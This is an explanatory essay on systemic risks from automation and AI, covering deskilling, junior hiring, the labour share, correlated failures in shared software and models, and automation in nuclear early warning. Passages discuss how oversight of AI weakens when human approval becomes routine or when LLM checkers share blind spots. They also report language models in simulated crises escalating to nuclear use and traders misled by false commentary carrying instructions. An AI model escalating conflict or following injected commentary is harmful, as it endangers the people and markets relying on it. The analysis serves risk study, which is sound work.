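Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the percentage of examinations in which they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. This is a rougher measure than the percentage in which they found an adenoma, because a polyp is any growth on the bowel wall.

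| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Their higher polyp detection rate afterwards seems to come from a change in who did the examinations, because three doctors who had found fewer polyps than average from the start did only 14 to 25 examinations each in the last phase. This later increase almost vanished once the analysis adjusted for differences between doctors.

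The experienced doctors showed no significant loss of skill. After they stopped using AI, their odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times what they had been at the start (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12), compared with 0.69 times in Poland. A loss as large as Poland's therefore looks unlikely in Norway, but a smaller one is still possible. AI also did not measurably help these doctors while they were using it, so they may never have come to rely on it.

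Pedersen and colleagues suggest another explanation. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when Budzyń and colleagues measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The loss of skill might fade once a doctor works without AI again. A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues also found that detection without AI did not decline after AI was introduced, although doctors' skills may change over three years for other reasons.

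If the loss is temporary, people could recover from a planned withdrawal of AI. A sudden failure would be more like the situation in Poland, because doctors would have to rely on the skill they had that day. Even so, a drop from 28.4% to 22.4% would leave them able to do most of the job. Neither study tests the more serious possibility that a generation never learns the work because AI was there from the start. All the Norwegian doctors had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the study began.

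### Jobs for beginners

People usually learn a profession in junior jobs, so a lasting fall in junior hiring could leave a society with too few experts later. In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US published a report on white-collar work in the United States. RAISE US is a nonprofit that helps workers adapt to AI. Its partners include Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic, according to *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026).

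According to the report described in *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), the country has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than it would have if the growth of 2005 to 2019 had continued. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the gap to employers not hiring people rather than to layoffs.

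They warn that AI may not explain the whole gap. Higher interest rates may have discouraged hiring, and companies that overhired during the pandemic may still be correcting for it. The estimate also depends on extending an old trend for about seven years. White-collar employment growth just 0.7 percentage points a year below that trend since the end of 2019, whatever the cause, would produce the entire gap.

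The timing also suggests that AI is not the whole cause of the decline in office jobs. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) reports that employment in the main white-collar sectors peaked in November 2022 and had fallen by 1.9% by February 2026. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, so few employers could have replaced anyone with it when the decline began. But these sectors' output kept growing, as one would expect if AI later allowed firms to produce more with fewer people. Overstaffed firms could also have cut jobs without losing output.

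Comparisons between industries give stronger evidence on young workers. *You're (not) Hired*, a US Census Bureau working paper, uses employers' administrative records to compare combinations of industry and state with different exposure to AI. In the most exposed fifth of these combinations, statistically adjusted employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mostly because employers hired fewer of them.

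A slowdown that hit every industry equally could not produce this pattern. But industries exposed to AI may also be unusually sensitive to interest rates. Hiring also fell immediately after ChatGPT appeared, which is surprisingly fast for a technology firms had barely tried. The report by Burning Glass and RAISE US found a smaller effect in job advertisements. In industries that use AI widely, the share of postings for entry-level jobs in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its average since 2021, while it hardly changed in the economy as a whole.

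AI has therefore probably reduced the hiring of young people in some occupations, though by how much is uncertain. This is more directly relevant to collective control than the total number of jobs. An economy can lose office jobs and gain others without anyone losing the ability to run it. But if firms stop training junior lawyers, analysts and programmers, in 20 years they may have nobody who can judge whether AI is doing the work properly. A few years of weak hiring do not show that this will happen, since firms that ran short of experts could start training people again.

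### Who receives the income?

The labour share is the measure closest to the economic part of Kulveit and colleagues' argument. It is roughly the part of business output that goes to workers as pay, with the rest going to owners. In the second quarter of 2026 it was 52.8% in the United States, the lowest on record, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. Reuters reports in *Fed's Barr* (2026) that it had stayed between about 60% and 65% from the Second World War until early this century.

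Employees' pay as a share of gross domestic income, a broader measure that covers all the income the economy generates, has also fallen. It was 49.6% in the third quarter of 2026, the smallest share in nearly a century, while the share going to corporate profits reached a record high, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026).

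Most of this decline happened too early for today's AI to have caused it. The labour share was 66.2% in late 1960 and has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010 (Phillips, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, 2026). So at least 9 of the 13.4 percentage points lost since 1960 were gone before ChatGPT existed. Economists disagree about how much of the long decline comes from automation, from workers' weaker bargaining power and from changes in how businesses record their income (International Business Times, *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output*, 2026).

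Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said in November 2026 that AI had so far displaced relatively few workers and might have added jobs. He expected its effect on labour's share of income to depend on competition between AI companies. Small businesses could share the gains if AI becomes cheap and widely available, but if a few companies dominate, more income will go to their owners and labour's share will keep falling.

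The share that workers have lost has gone to human owners, not to machines. The figures therefore fit a concentration of power in a small elite better than a loss of control by everyone, and Davidson considers the concentration of power more likely. The decline still matters for collective control because workers have less bargaining power when their labour is worth less to employers. But the labour share had been falling for decades before AI could do office work, so the record low is poor evidence that AI has begun a new process.

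### Who makes the decisions inside firms?

Income figures don't show who runs a firm. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* summarises an April 2026 report by a working group on generative AI at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which covered more than 20 companies in four groups of industries. Where the companies had introduced AI, employees spent more time supervising automated systems and less time operating processes by hand. The working group found no consistent change in the skills the jobs required.

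This looks like ordinary delegation. The employees still have jobs, and the companies still want a person to watch the system. If AI were already making people unnecessary, at least some of these supervisory jobs would probably be disappearing. But 20 or so companies are too few to show how common the change is, and it is unclear from the summary how much authority the supervisors have.

Supervision can also become a formality. Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argued in August 2026 that people who must repeatedly approve an AI agent's actions may pay less attention to each one. Someone who approves 400 actions in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. They also argued that long periods of automation may weaken the skills a supervisor needs. They wrote a position paper and did not run an experiment, but the Polish colonoscopy results give the second concern some support.

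Kulveit and colleagues proposed tracking AI's role in major corporate decisions, its shares of economic output and cultural content, and its use in making policy and law. These measures would track human influence more directly than employment figures do, though Kulveit and colleagues left open how large a change should prompt a response. A company whose staff catch serious mistakes every week may employ as many supervisors as one whose staff approve everything, so it would be more useful to measure how often supervisors overrule the AI, how often they are right to do so, and whether the firm could keep working if they switched it off.

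## Why do automated systems fail at the same time?

Automated systems can fail together because they share a component, because they run the same model or models trained on similar data, or because they react to one another, so that one system's mistake triggers another's. If a single firm's AI breaks down, the firm can turn to another supplier and its customers can go to a rival, but not if they all fail at once. Simultaneous failures don't require AI, and the largest so far came from ordinary software.

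### The arithmetic of a common cause

Suppose ten automated checkers inspect the same software, and each misses 1% of the faults. If their misses are independent, the chance that all ten miss a given fault is 0.01^10, or 10^-20. Even if they checked a billion faults a second, they would all miss the same fault only about once every 3,000 years.

Now suppose a tenth of each checker's misses come from a cause common to all ten, such as a type of fault that was missing from their training data. All ten checkers miss these faults, which make up a tenth of 1% of the total, so about one fault in a thousand gets through.

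| Number of checkers | Chance that all miss a fault, independent misses | Chance if a tenth of misses share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.00108 |
| 3 | 0.000001 | 0.001001 |
| 10 | 10^-20 | 0.001 |

The second checker is well worth having, but the third adds almost nothing. The correlation between any two checkers' misses in this example is only about 0.1, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Most correlations that researchers have measured between language models are higher.

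### One component in many places

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to software that runs deep inside Windows to detect attacks. The update's detection rules referred to 21 inputs, but the software supplied only 20. When it tried to read the 21st, it accessed memory it should not have, and Windows crashed. A bug in CrowdStrike's testing tool had let the update through, and the company sent it to customers around the world at the same time.

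CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then about 8.5 million machines had crashed, according to Microsoft. Many could not start up far enough to receive the correction, so staff had to restart each one and delete a file by hand. About 99% of the affected software was running again after ten days. Parametrix, which analyses risk for insurers, estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft. Fewer than 1% of Windows machines had crashed, but they included many that airlines, hospitals and banks relied on.

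Cloud computing creates the same risk. On 20 October 2025, two automated programs at Amazon interfered with each other while updating the internet address of a database service, and left the address blank. Amazon restored the database within about three hours, but full recovery took about 15 because so many of its other services depended on the database. Early loss estimates were well below those for the CrowdStrike outage.

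AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, depend on the same few suppliers. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), an analysis of how insurers could cover AI agents, warns that an outage or attack at one major infrastructure provider could take a substantial fraction of these agents offline. Many businesses could also face new risks at once if a provider withdrew a model they all used.

### Systems that react to one another

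The sociologist Charles Perrow studied the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some accidents result from how a system is arranged. He looked at two properties, complexity and tight coupling. In a complex system, parts interact in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot see directly. In a tightly coupled system, steps follow quickly in a fixed order with little slack, so a failure spreads before anyone understands it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because staff can move a cancelled lecture to next week, whereas a dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple.

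Perrow expected serious accidents sooner or later in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. He called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the structure of the system, even if they are rare. The two properties also require opposite kinds of management. Operators of a complex system need freedom to improvise, but a tightly coupled one leaves no time for that and needs strict, rehearsed procedures. Adding safety devices may not help, since each one can interact with the rest of the system in new ways.

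Researchers who studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control objected that some organisations run such systems for decades with few serious accidents, because they train constantly and build in redundancy. Perrow's theory doesn't predict how often accidents will happen, so it is more useful for finding dangerous arrangements than for estimating risk.

#### The Flash Crash

Financial markets have both of Perrow's properties. On 6 May 2010, an American fund manager set a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, whose price followed the US stock market. According to the two US market regulators, the program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed trading firms bought the contracts and passed them back and forth among themselves. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. It finished in about 20 minutes,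 whereas an earlier sale of the same size had taken more than five hours.

As prices fell, many automated traders stopped trading, just as their designers had intended, which removed most of the buyers. Some shares sold for one cent and others for $100,000. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was down almost 1,000 points, or about 9%, and shares had lost roughly $1 trillion in value. A five-second pause in the futures market stopped the fall there, and about 15 minutes later most shares were back near their earlier prices. Exchanges then cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

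People still disagree about how much that one sale mattered. A trader in London, Navinder Sarao, later pleaded guilty to placing orders he meant to cancel, which made it look as if more people wanted to sell. But whether the sale or his orders mattered more, the crash would not have happened without the reactions of many other programs that were working normally.

#### Knight Capital

In late July 2012, a technician at the trading firm Knight Capital missed one of eight servers when installing new software. The software went live on 1 August. It reused a switch that had once turned on an old program, which was still on the eighth server. The old program no longer counted the shares it had traded, so it kept sending orders. While looking for the cause, staff removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, and the old program started up there too.

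Knight made about 4 million trades in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and lost more than $460 million. Investors rescued it within days, and a rival took it over the following year. The trades moved the prices of some shares, but the wider market kept working. The main difference between this case and CrowdStrike is that no other firm ran Knight's old program.

#### The Iberian blackout

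The blackout of 28 April 2025 in Spain and Portugal affected far more people than Knight's failure did. The voltage in the Spanish grid rose too high, and automatic protection disconnected some power plants. Several of those plants had been helping to hold the voltage down, so it rose further and more plants disconnected. Within seconds, tens of millions of people had no electricity. Operators had both national grids running again within about 16 hours, and the main Spanish employers' federation estimated the cost at about €1.6 billion. Much of the protection worked as intended, disconnecting individual plants to save them from damage, but together these disconnections brought down the grid.

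### When everyone uses the best algorithm

Monoculture, the use of the same or very similar models by many decision-makers, is usually compared to planting a single crop, which does well until a disease arrives. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that monoculture can do harm even without a shock like that disease. In their model, two firms each want to hire one person. Each firm ranks the candidates, either with its own evaluator or with an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then choose in random order, and each hires its highest-ranked candidate still available.

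Their theorem holds under two conditions. First, when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice must be better on average than its second. Second, a firm must do better when its rival ranks candidates less accurately. If both conditions hold, then however accurate the human evaluators are, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm will prefer to its own evaluators, whatever the other firm does, even though both firms would make better hires on average if both kept their evaluators.

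Suppose only one of three candidates is any good. A human evaluator ranks that candidate first 50% of the time, second 25% and last 25%. For the algorithm, the figures are 60%, 20% and 20%. These numbers are invented, but they fit the pattern the theorem describes.

| | Chance that Firm 1 hires the good candidate | Chance that Firm 2 does | Chance that either does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both use their own evaluators | 40.6% | 40.6% | 81.3% |
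| Only Firm 1 uses the algorithm | 47.5% | 37.5% | 85.0% |
| Both use the algorithm | 40.0% | 40.0% | 80.0% |

In one example, two competing firms can use the same algorithm to rank job applicants. Each firm gains by switching to the algorithm, whatever the other does, so both switch and both end up slightly worse off than before. When the algorithm is wrong about its first choice, the second firm has to hire from the same mistaken ranking, whereas an independent evaluator would have reassessed the remaining applicants.

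The loss in this example is small. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) proves that in a broader version of the model, with any number of firms, the total value of the people hired is at least half of what the best possible choice of rankings would give. (Raghavan's co-author was Jon Kleinberg.) *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), a philosophical defence, also concludes that monoculture is less of a problem than its critics suppose, and warns against relying on a quick analogy with farming.

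The limit of one half, however, assumes that rankings are more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one. If an algorithm can be badly and systematically wrong, the loss has no limit. The result is therefore reassuring under ordinary conditions, but not when those conditions change and the shared algorithm starts to mislead everyone who uses it.

### How often do different models make the same mistake?

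Different models often make the same mistakes, so using models from different companies may not prevent simultaneous failures. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models, mostly to multiple-choice questions. When both models in a pair answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one set of questions, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another set, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

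When two models were both wrong, they were more likely to make the same mistake if they came from the same company. This was also true of more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. As models improve, their remaining mistakes may therefore become more alike.

Later studies mostly support this. The table gives the correlation between models' errors in three of these studies, where 0 means the errors are unrelated.

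| Study | Task | Correlation of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli | Nine models judge whether one sentence follows from another | 0.39 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two answers | 0.56 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast events | 0.77 |

For comparison, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) gives a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that their three models, each at least 91% accurate, made the same error together 7.7 times as often as if their errors had been independent.

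A standard formula turns these correlations into a number of independent opinions. If *n* judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the judges carry about as much information as

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used nine models from seven model families. With ρ at 0.391, they were worth 2.18 independent judges, and no number of additional judges with the same correlation could bring the total above 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6.

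Better models don't always make more similar mistakes. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compared models on 62 tasks and found that the errors of the two best, Claude and Gemini, were almost unrelated (0.12), while those of the weaker models were very similar (0.90). Kim and colleagues found the opposite, so the pattern may depend on the task.

Some answers counted as shared mistakes may be correct. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined seven test questions on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same answer and were marked wrong. For six of them, the official answer was wrong or more than one answer was right. The answers Kohli counted as correct came from a majority vote of 100 people, who often disagreed. Hard questions could also make models fail together without any deeper similarity between them, but Kohli estimated that difficulty explained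 only 7% to 14% of the panel's shortfall on the main set of questions.

### Why agreement can pass for confirmation

People treat agreement between separate reviewers as evidence that something is true. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* points out that when the reviewers share a blind spot, a failure of the whole group looks exactly like a successful check. In both cases, every reviewer gives the same confident answer.

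Kohli's results show how misleading agreement between models can be. All nine models were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 questions, while nine independent judges of the same quality would be expected to share fewer than one error. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% for independent judges. Someone who trusted a unanimous verdict would therefore be wrong about once in 11 cases instead of once in 10,000.

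Having models vote doesn't correct the errors they share. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model knew the answer to 98.4% of the questions, but nobody could tell which one without already knowing the answer. When models failed, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time.

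The problem matters most where companies use one AI system to check another. Kim and colleagues found that a model judging other models overrates those less accurate than itself, because it marks their wrong answers as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. A supervisor who has 72 seconds to approve each of an agent's actions will probably look less closely at those a second model has already approved.

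### AI traders and the financial authorities

In trading, automated systems both share models and react to one another. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models the same 64 trading situations and removed the part of each response that only corrected a wrong price. The remaining parts were more similar between more capable models, and whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. Averaging over any number of such traders could remove only about half of the variation that a single trader would produce.

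They then let language models trade in a simulated market alongside traders who bought and sold at random. The more language models there were, the more closely the price followed the asset's true value. In another version, they gave every model the same false commentary that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high. When all the traders were language models, the pricing error was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone.

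This was a harsh test, since the commentary included instructions for the models and every trader in a given run used the same model. A real market has people and programs that read other things. The more lasting lesson is that similarity speeds up correction when the shared information is right and makes errors worse when it is wrong, so a long calm period is poor evidence of safety.

Whether systems fail together also depends on the type of AI. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) simulated investors who could withdraw their money. Q-learning programs, the simple kind that learned to keep prices high in the pricing experiments, were prone to extreme mass withdrawals that resembled bank runs. Language models were less prone to these but behaved unpredictably.

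Financial authorities have mostly published warnings about these risks, not evidence of harm. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, says that AI is deepening the connections between financial firms through common technologies and providers. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the same assessment considered what might happen if many AI agents responded to similar information. The supply of willing buyers and sellers ran out in the Flash Crash. Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, said that trading agents could threaten that supply, according to Jakubowski (2026) in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*.

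AI does not yet seem to be making many large trades without people. In *Agents of change*, Bank of England deputy governor Breeden (2026) said in June that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. The Bank of England is also helping the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, to run *Project Logos* (2026), in which central banks will watch language models manage investments in a simulated market. The authorities are still trying to find out whether such agents would make the same trades at the same time.

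Financial authorities are more worried for now about attacks and shared suppliers. In August, Andrew Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, told G20 finance ministers that cyber risk was the most immediate concern about the most advanced AI (FSB, 2026). The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that firms and public authorities rely heavily on a few outside providers. Breeden told authorities to treat disruption of many firms at once as more likely than before, and cited the CrowdStrike update to show that a security fix can cause such disruption.

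### Halts, staged updates and diversity

#### Trading halts

A trading halt gives people time to think, which loosens the coupling between systems. The five-second pause in 2010 worked, and US regulators afterwards introduced pauses for individual shares and set market-wide halts to trigger at a smaller fall in prices. Market-wide halts stopped trading four times in March 2020, and trading resumed each time.

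Halts can also backfire. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that closed its stock markets for the day after a fall of 7%. The rule closed the markets twice in four trading days, apparently in part because investors rushed to sell before a halt, and regulators suspended it. Halts need a central exchange that can impose them. In a paper for a forum of the ECB (2026), the economist Tobias Adrian warned that they may be less effective in private or fragmented markets, where AI could make trading much faster.

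Breeden raised the possibility of a switch that would limit or stop trading across a market if faulty AI models caused a collapse. The switch would stop the immediate losses, but a pause helps only if somebody uses it to find better information. Otherwise, traders that relied on the same false commentary would probably keep selling when the market reopened.

#### Staged updates

If CrowdStrike had sent its update to 1% of customers first, about 85,000 machines might have crashed instead of 8.5 million, and staff would have noticed within minutes. The company later adopted staged releases for such updates. Staged releases are probably the cheapest remedy, and they work well against faults that appear quickly.

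A staged rollout does little about a fault that stays hidden until some rare event, because every stage will have passed by then. It also takes time, which is a problem for security updates. Breeden noted that once a fix is public, attackers can study it to find the weakness it repairs, then exploit that weakness against anyone who has not installed the fix. A partly finished update can also be dangerous. Knight Capital's losses began because seven servers had the new software and one had the old.

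#### Diversity of models

Of the three remedies, only diversity reduces the common cause, and buying from several companies is not enough to provide it. Hossain and colleagues found that the best models from different providers shared about as many errors as models from a single provider. Adding five weaker open models to a panel of six leading ones made the panel equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9. Yet on the main test, the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strongest models alone. The mixed panel did better on a second test, about safety.

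A firm that chooses a less accurate model to add variety bears the loss of accuracy itself, while much of the benefit goes to others. Neither of Kleinberg and Raghavan's two firms can solve this problem alone. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, similarly argues that interactions between agents from different organisations can cause failures that no single organisation's controls can address. Regulators could require variety, but they would have to measure shared errors, because counting suppliers would not reveal them.

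A firm can still protect itself by checking its AI with something that works differently. Gradient Institute suggests human review and checks based on fixed rules. Even a poor check of this kind can be valuable. In the example of the ten checkers, adding an eleventh of the same kind would leave the chance of a missed fault at 0.001, while adding one that missed half of all faults, but for unrelated reasons, would cut that chance to 0.0005.

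## Could such failures grow into a global catastrophe?

Nuclear war is the fastest way for an automated error to become a global catastrophe. Warning systems have falsely reported nuclear attacks, and people caught the errors partly because other sensors detected no attack. More slowly, many smaller harms could weaken a society until it cannot withstand a shock. Either catastrophe would be existential only if the survivors could never recover.

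### The false alarms of 1979 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which watches for missiles, showed a mass Soviet attack because test software that simulated one had got into the live display. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), an aide woke President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, to report about 250 missiles, then rang back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski knew the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. He was a minute from calling Carter when the aide rang again to say other warning systems had detected nothing.

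Officers found the error by comparing NORAD's display with data that the satellites and radars also sent directly to other command centres. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Carter, in a memo reproduced in Odom, Brzezinski and Brown's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), that officers noticed inconsistencies within a minute and judged the alarm false in less than six. The military had launched fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president aboard, but had not activated any bombers carrying nuclear weapons. Brown's account may be too reassuring, because the National Security Archive reports, in a separate summary of declassified records, that NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack was under way.

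On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had about ten minutes to decide whether the attack was real, and reported it as a false alarm. According to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), he said he did so because his superiors had told him to expect a massive attack, not five missiles, and because ground radars showed nothing. Investigators later found that sunlight reflected from the tops of clouds had triggered the satellite warning.

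Others could probably still have prevented a war if Petrov had judged the alarm to be real. The computer had already sent the alarm up the chain of command, where several other command posts would have assessed it. At the time, Soviet forces also planned to retaliate only after nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet soil. But both alarms came on days when neither side expected an attack. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued that American officers might have launched bombers, or done something worse, if their false alarms had coincided with a political crisis or a Soviet missile test.

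### How automation could remove the safeguards

In both cases, people had a second source of evidence, a few minutes to check it, and enough doubt to do so. Automation could weaken all three.

In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, Agahi (2026) describes existing US early-warning systems as semi-automated and notes that AI could improve how they process, verify and present information. A better program might well recognise sunlight on clouds. But if the same AI system interprets both the satellite and the radar data, a single mistake can make the two sensors appear to agree.

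Suppose satellites raise two false alarms a year, and radar independently shows a false attack during one in 1,000 of them. Officers would then see a false attack on both systems about once in 500 years. If shared software caused a tenth of the satellite errors to appear on the radar display too, this would happen about once in five years. These numbers are invented, but the effect is the same as with the ten software checkers, whose shared blind spots made the extra checks almost useless.

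Keeping a person in the loop may not solve the problem, as the physicist Pavel Podvig argues in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023). On 3 June 1980, a faulty chip costing less than 50 cents put the digit 2 into NORAD messages that were sent only to test the line and should have reported zero missiles. Officers at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers, could see from satellites and radars that nothing was coming, yet they ordered crews to start their engines. The alert took 33 minutes to end. The fault came back three days later, and the crews started their engines again even though the military knew about the fault by then.

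Podvig reasons that if people gave so much weight to a few random digits, they might give even more to a detailed assessment from an advanced AI system. In 1980 they could call NORAD to ask whether the numbers were real. A similar call would be less useful if nobody at NORAD knew how the AI had reached its conclusion.

Leaders would also have little time to respond. Satellites could give 25 to 30 minutes' warning of missiles from the Soviet Union, but missiles from submarines near the coast could arrive much sooner. AI could give leaders more time to decide by analysing the data faster, or less time if a rival used it to plan and carry out attacks more quickly. *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026) warns that current systems could speed up escalation and overwhelm leaders with information during a crisis.

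Conventional war has already sped up in this way. Using the Maven Smart System, which helps identify targets, 20 people in one US Army corps matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people during the invasion of Iraq. In the 2026 war against Iran, the system reportedly got information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. A country under such rapid attack might fear losing its nuclear weapons before it could use them.

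Two warning systems can also react to each other. After the American false alarms, journalists asked whether Soviet officers might see the US alert and respond with their own, setting off a chain reaction. A Pentagon official could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones. The Soviet Union later built Perimeter, a semi-automatic system for retaliating if its leaders were dead or out of contact. It still relied on a few people in a bunker to act once it had detected signs such as nuclear explosions.

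### Do soldiers trust machines too much?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's good advice. Both can cause deaths. In 1988, the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian, according to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026).

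Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Each person had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly. An AI system or a human analyst then gave advice, and the person could change their answer.

In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. These percentages understate the problem because they include trials in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the cadets followed it an estimated 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%. Both groups failed to follow correct advice in about 45% of all trials, although some participants may have been confident in their first answer.

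The comparison is imperfect because the public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. Knowledge of AI may explain part of the difference. Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), an earlier experiment on 9,000 adults, found that automation bias was strongest among people who knew a little about AI and levelled off among those who knew the most.

Experienced personnel may be even more sceptical. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a military targeting system, tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel and found no automation bias. Participants were less willing to approve a strike when the information came from AI than when it came from human intelligence officers, especially if many civilians might die (Shereshevsky, *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, 2026). The gap disappeared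 when participants received more detailed information. The Australian Army Research Centre describes simulations in which people did not necessarily give any weight to AI advice.

People may behave more carefully in an experiment than in a war. A reader commenting on Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026) pointed to reports that Israeli operators in Gaza had approved some AI-recommended targets in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think those early reports were probably wrong, and that how the system was used reflected how much uncertainty commanders had agreed to accept. If so, the danger came from the rules for using the system rather than from individual operators' trust in it.

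These experiments are good evidence that soldiers do not automatically obey AI, but weaker evidence about nuclear warning. Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias only in rounds where people could check the advice by looking at the aircraft. An officer who sees only an AI system's combined assessment could not make that check. The cadets also changed their answers almost twice as often when they heard that the adviser had been tested extensively, and officers would presumably hear the same about any nuclear warning system.

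### Language models in simulated crises

Leaders might also ask AI what to do. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five language models play the governments of eight fictional countries. All five sometimes escalated conflicts unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. In 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London reported on 21 crisis games that GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played against one another. In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons.

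These models planned their moves and reasoned about their opponents, so the results are only partly relevant to catastrophes that need no planning. The games also left out most of what restrains real leaders, including the people who would have to carry out an order. Still, the results suggest that a government should not substitute a model's advice for an independent check.

### What governments have promised

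In 2022 the United States said that it would keep a person "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made similar commitments. In November 2024, presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia joined neither the 2022 commitments nor the 2024 agreement. A year later the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, but the United States and Russia voted against it.

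These commitments are not treaties, and other countries can't check whether a government keeps them. A promise that a person will decide wouldn't have prevented the false alarms, since people were already making the decisions. The American wording is more useful than most because it covers the information that reaches the president as well as the final order.

In September 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative warned in *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* that countries are adding AI before they have the safeguards to manage it. It called on every nuclear-armed state to review how its systems could fail. Such a review could check whether officers would still see the raw data from each sensor, which a general promise of human control does not guarantee.

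### From many small harms to a collapse

In Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, a catastrophe builds up from local damage caused by many ordinary AI systems. The damage spreads only along particular connections, such as from banks to employers, but each disruption leaves society less able to correct the next one. She contrasts this with a decisive hypothesis, in which a single superintelligent AI causes the catastrophe. Almost every part of society is connected to that AI, so the damage spreads everywhere and nothing slows it down.

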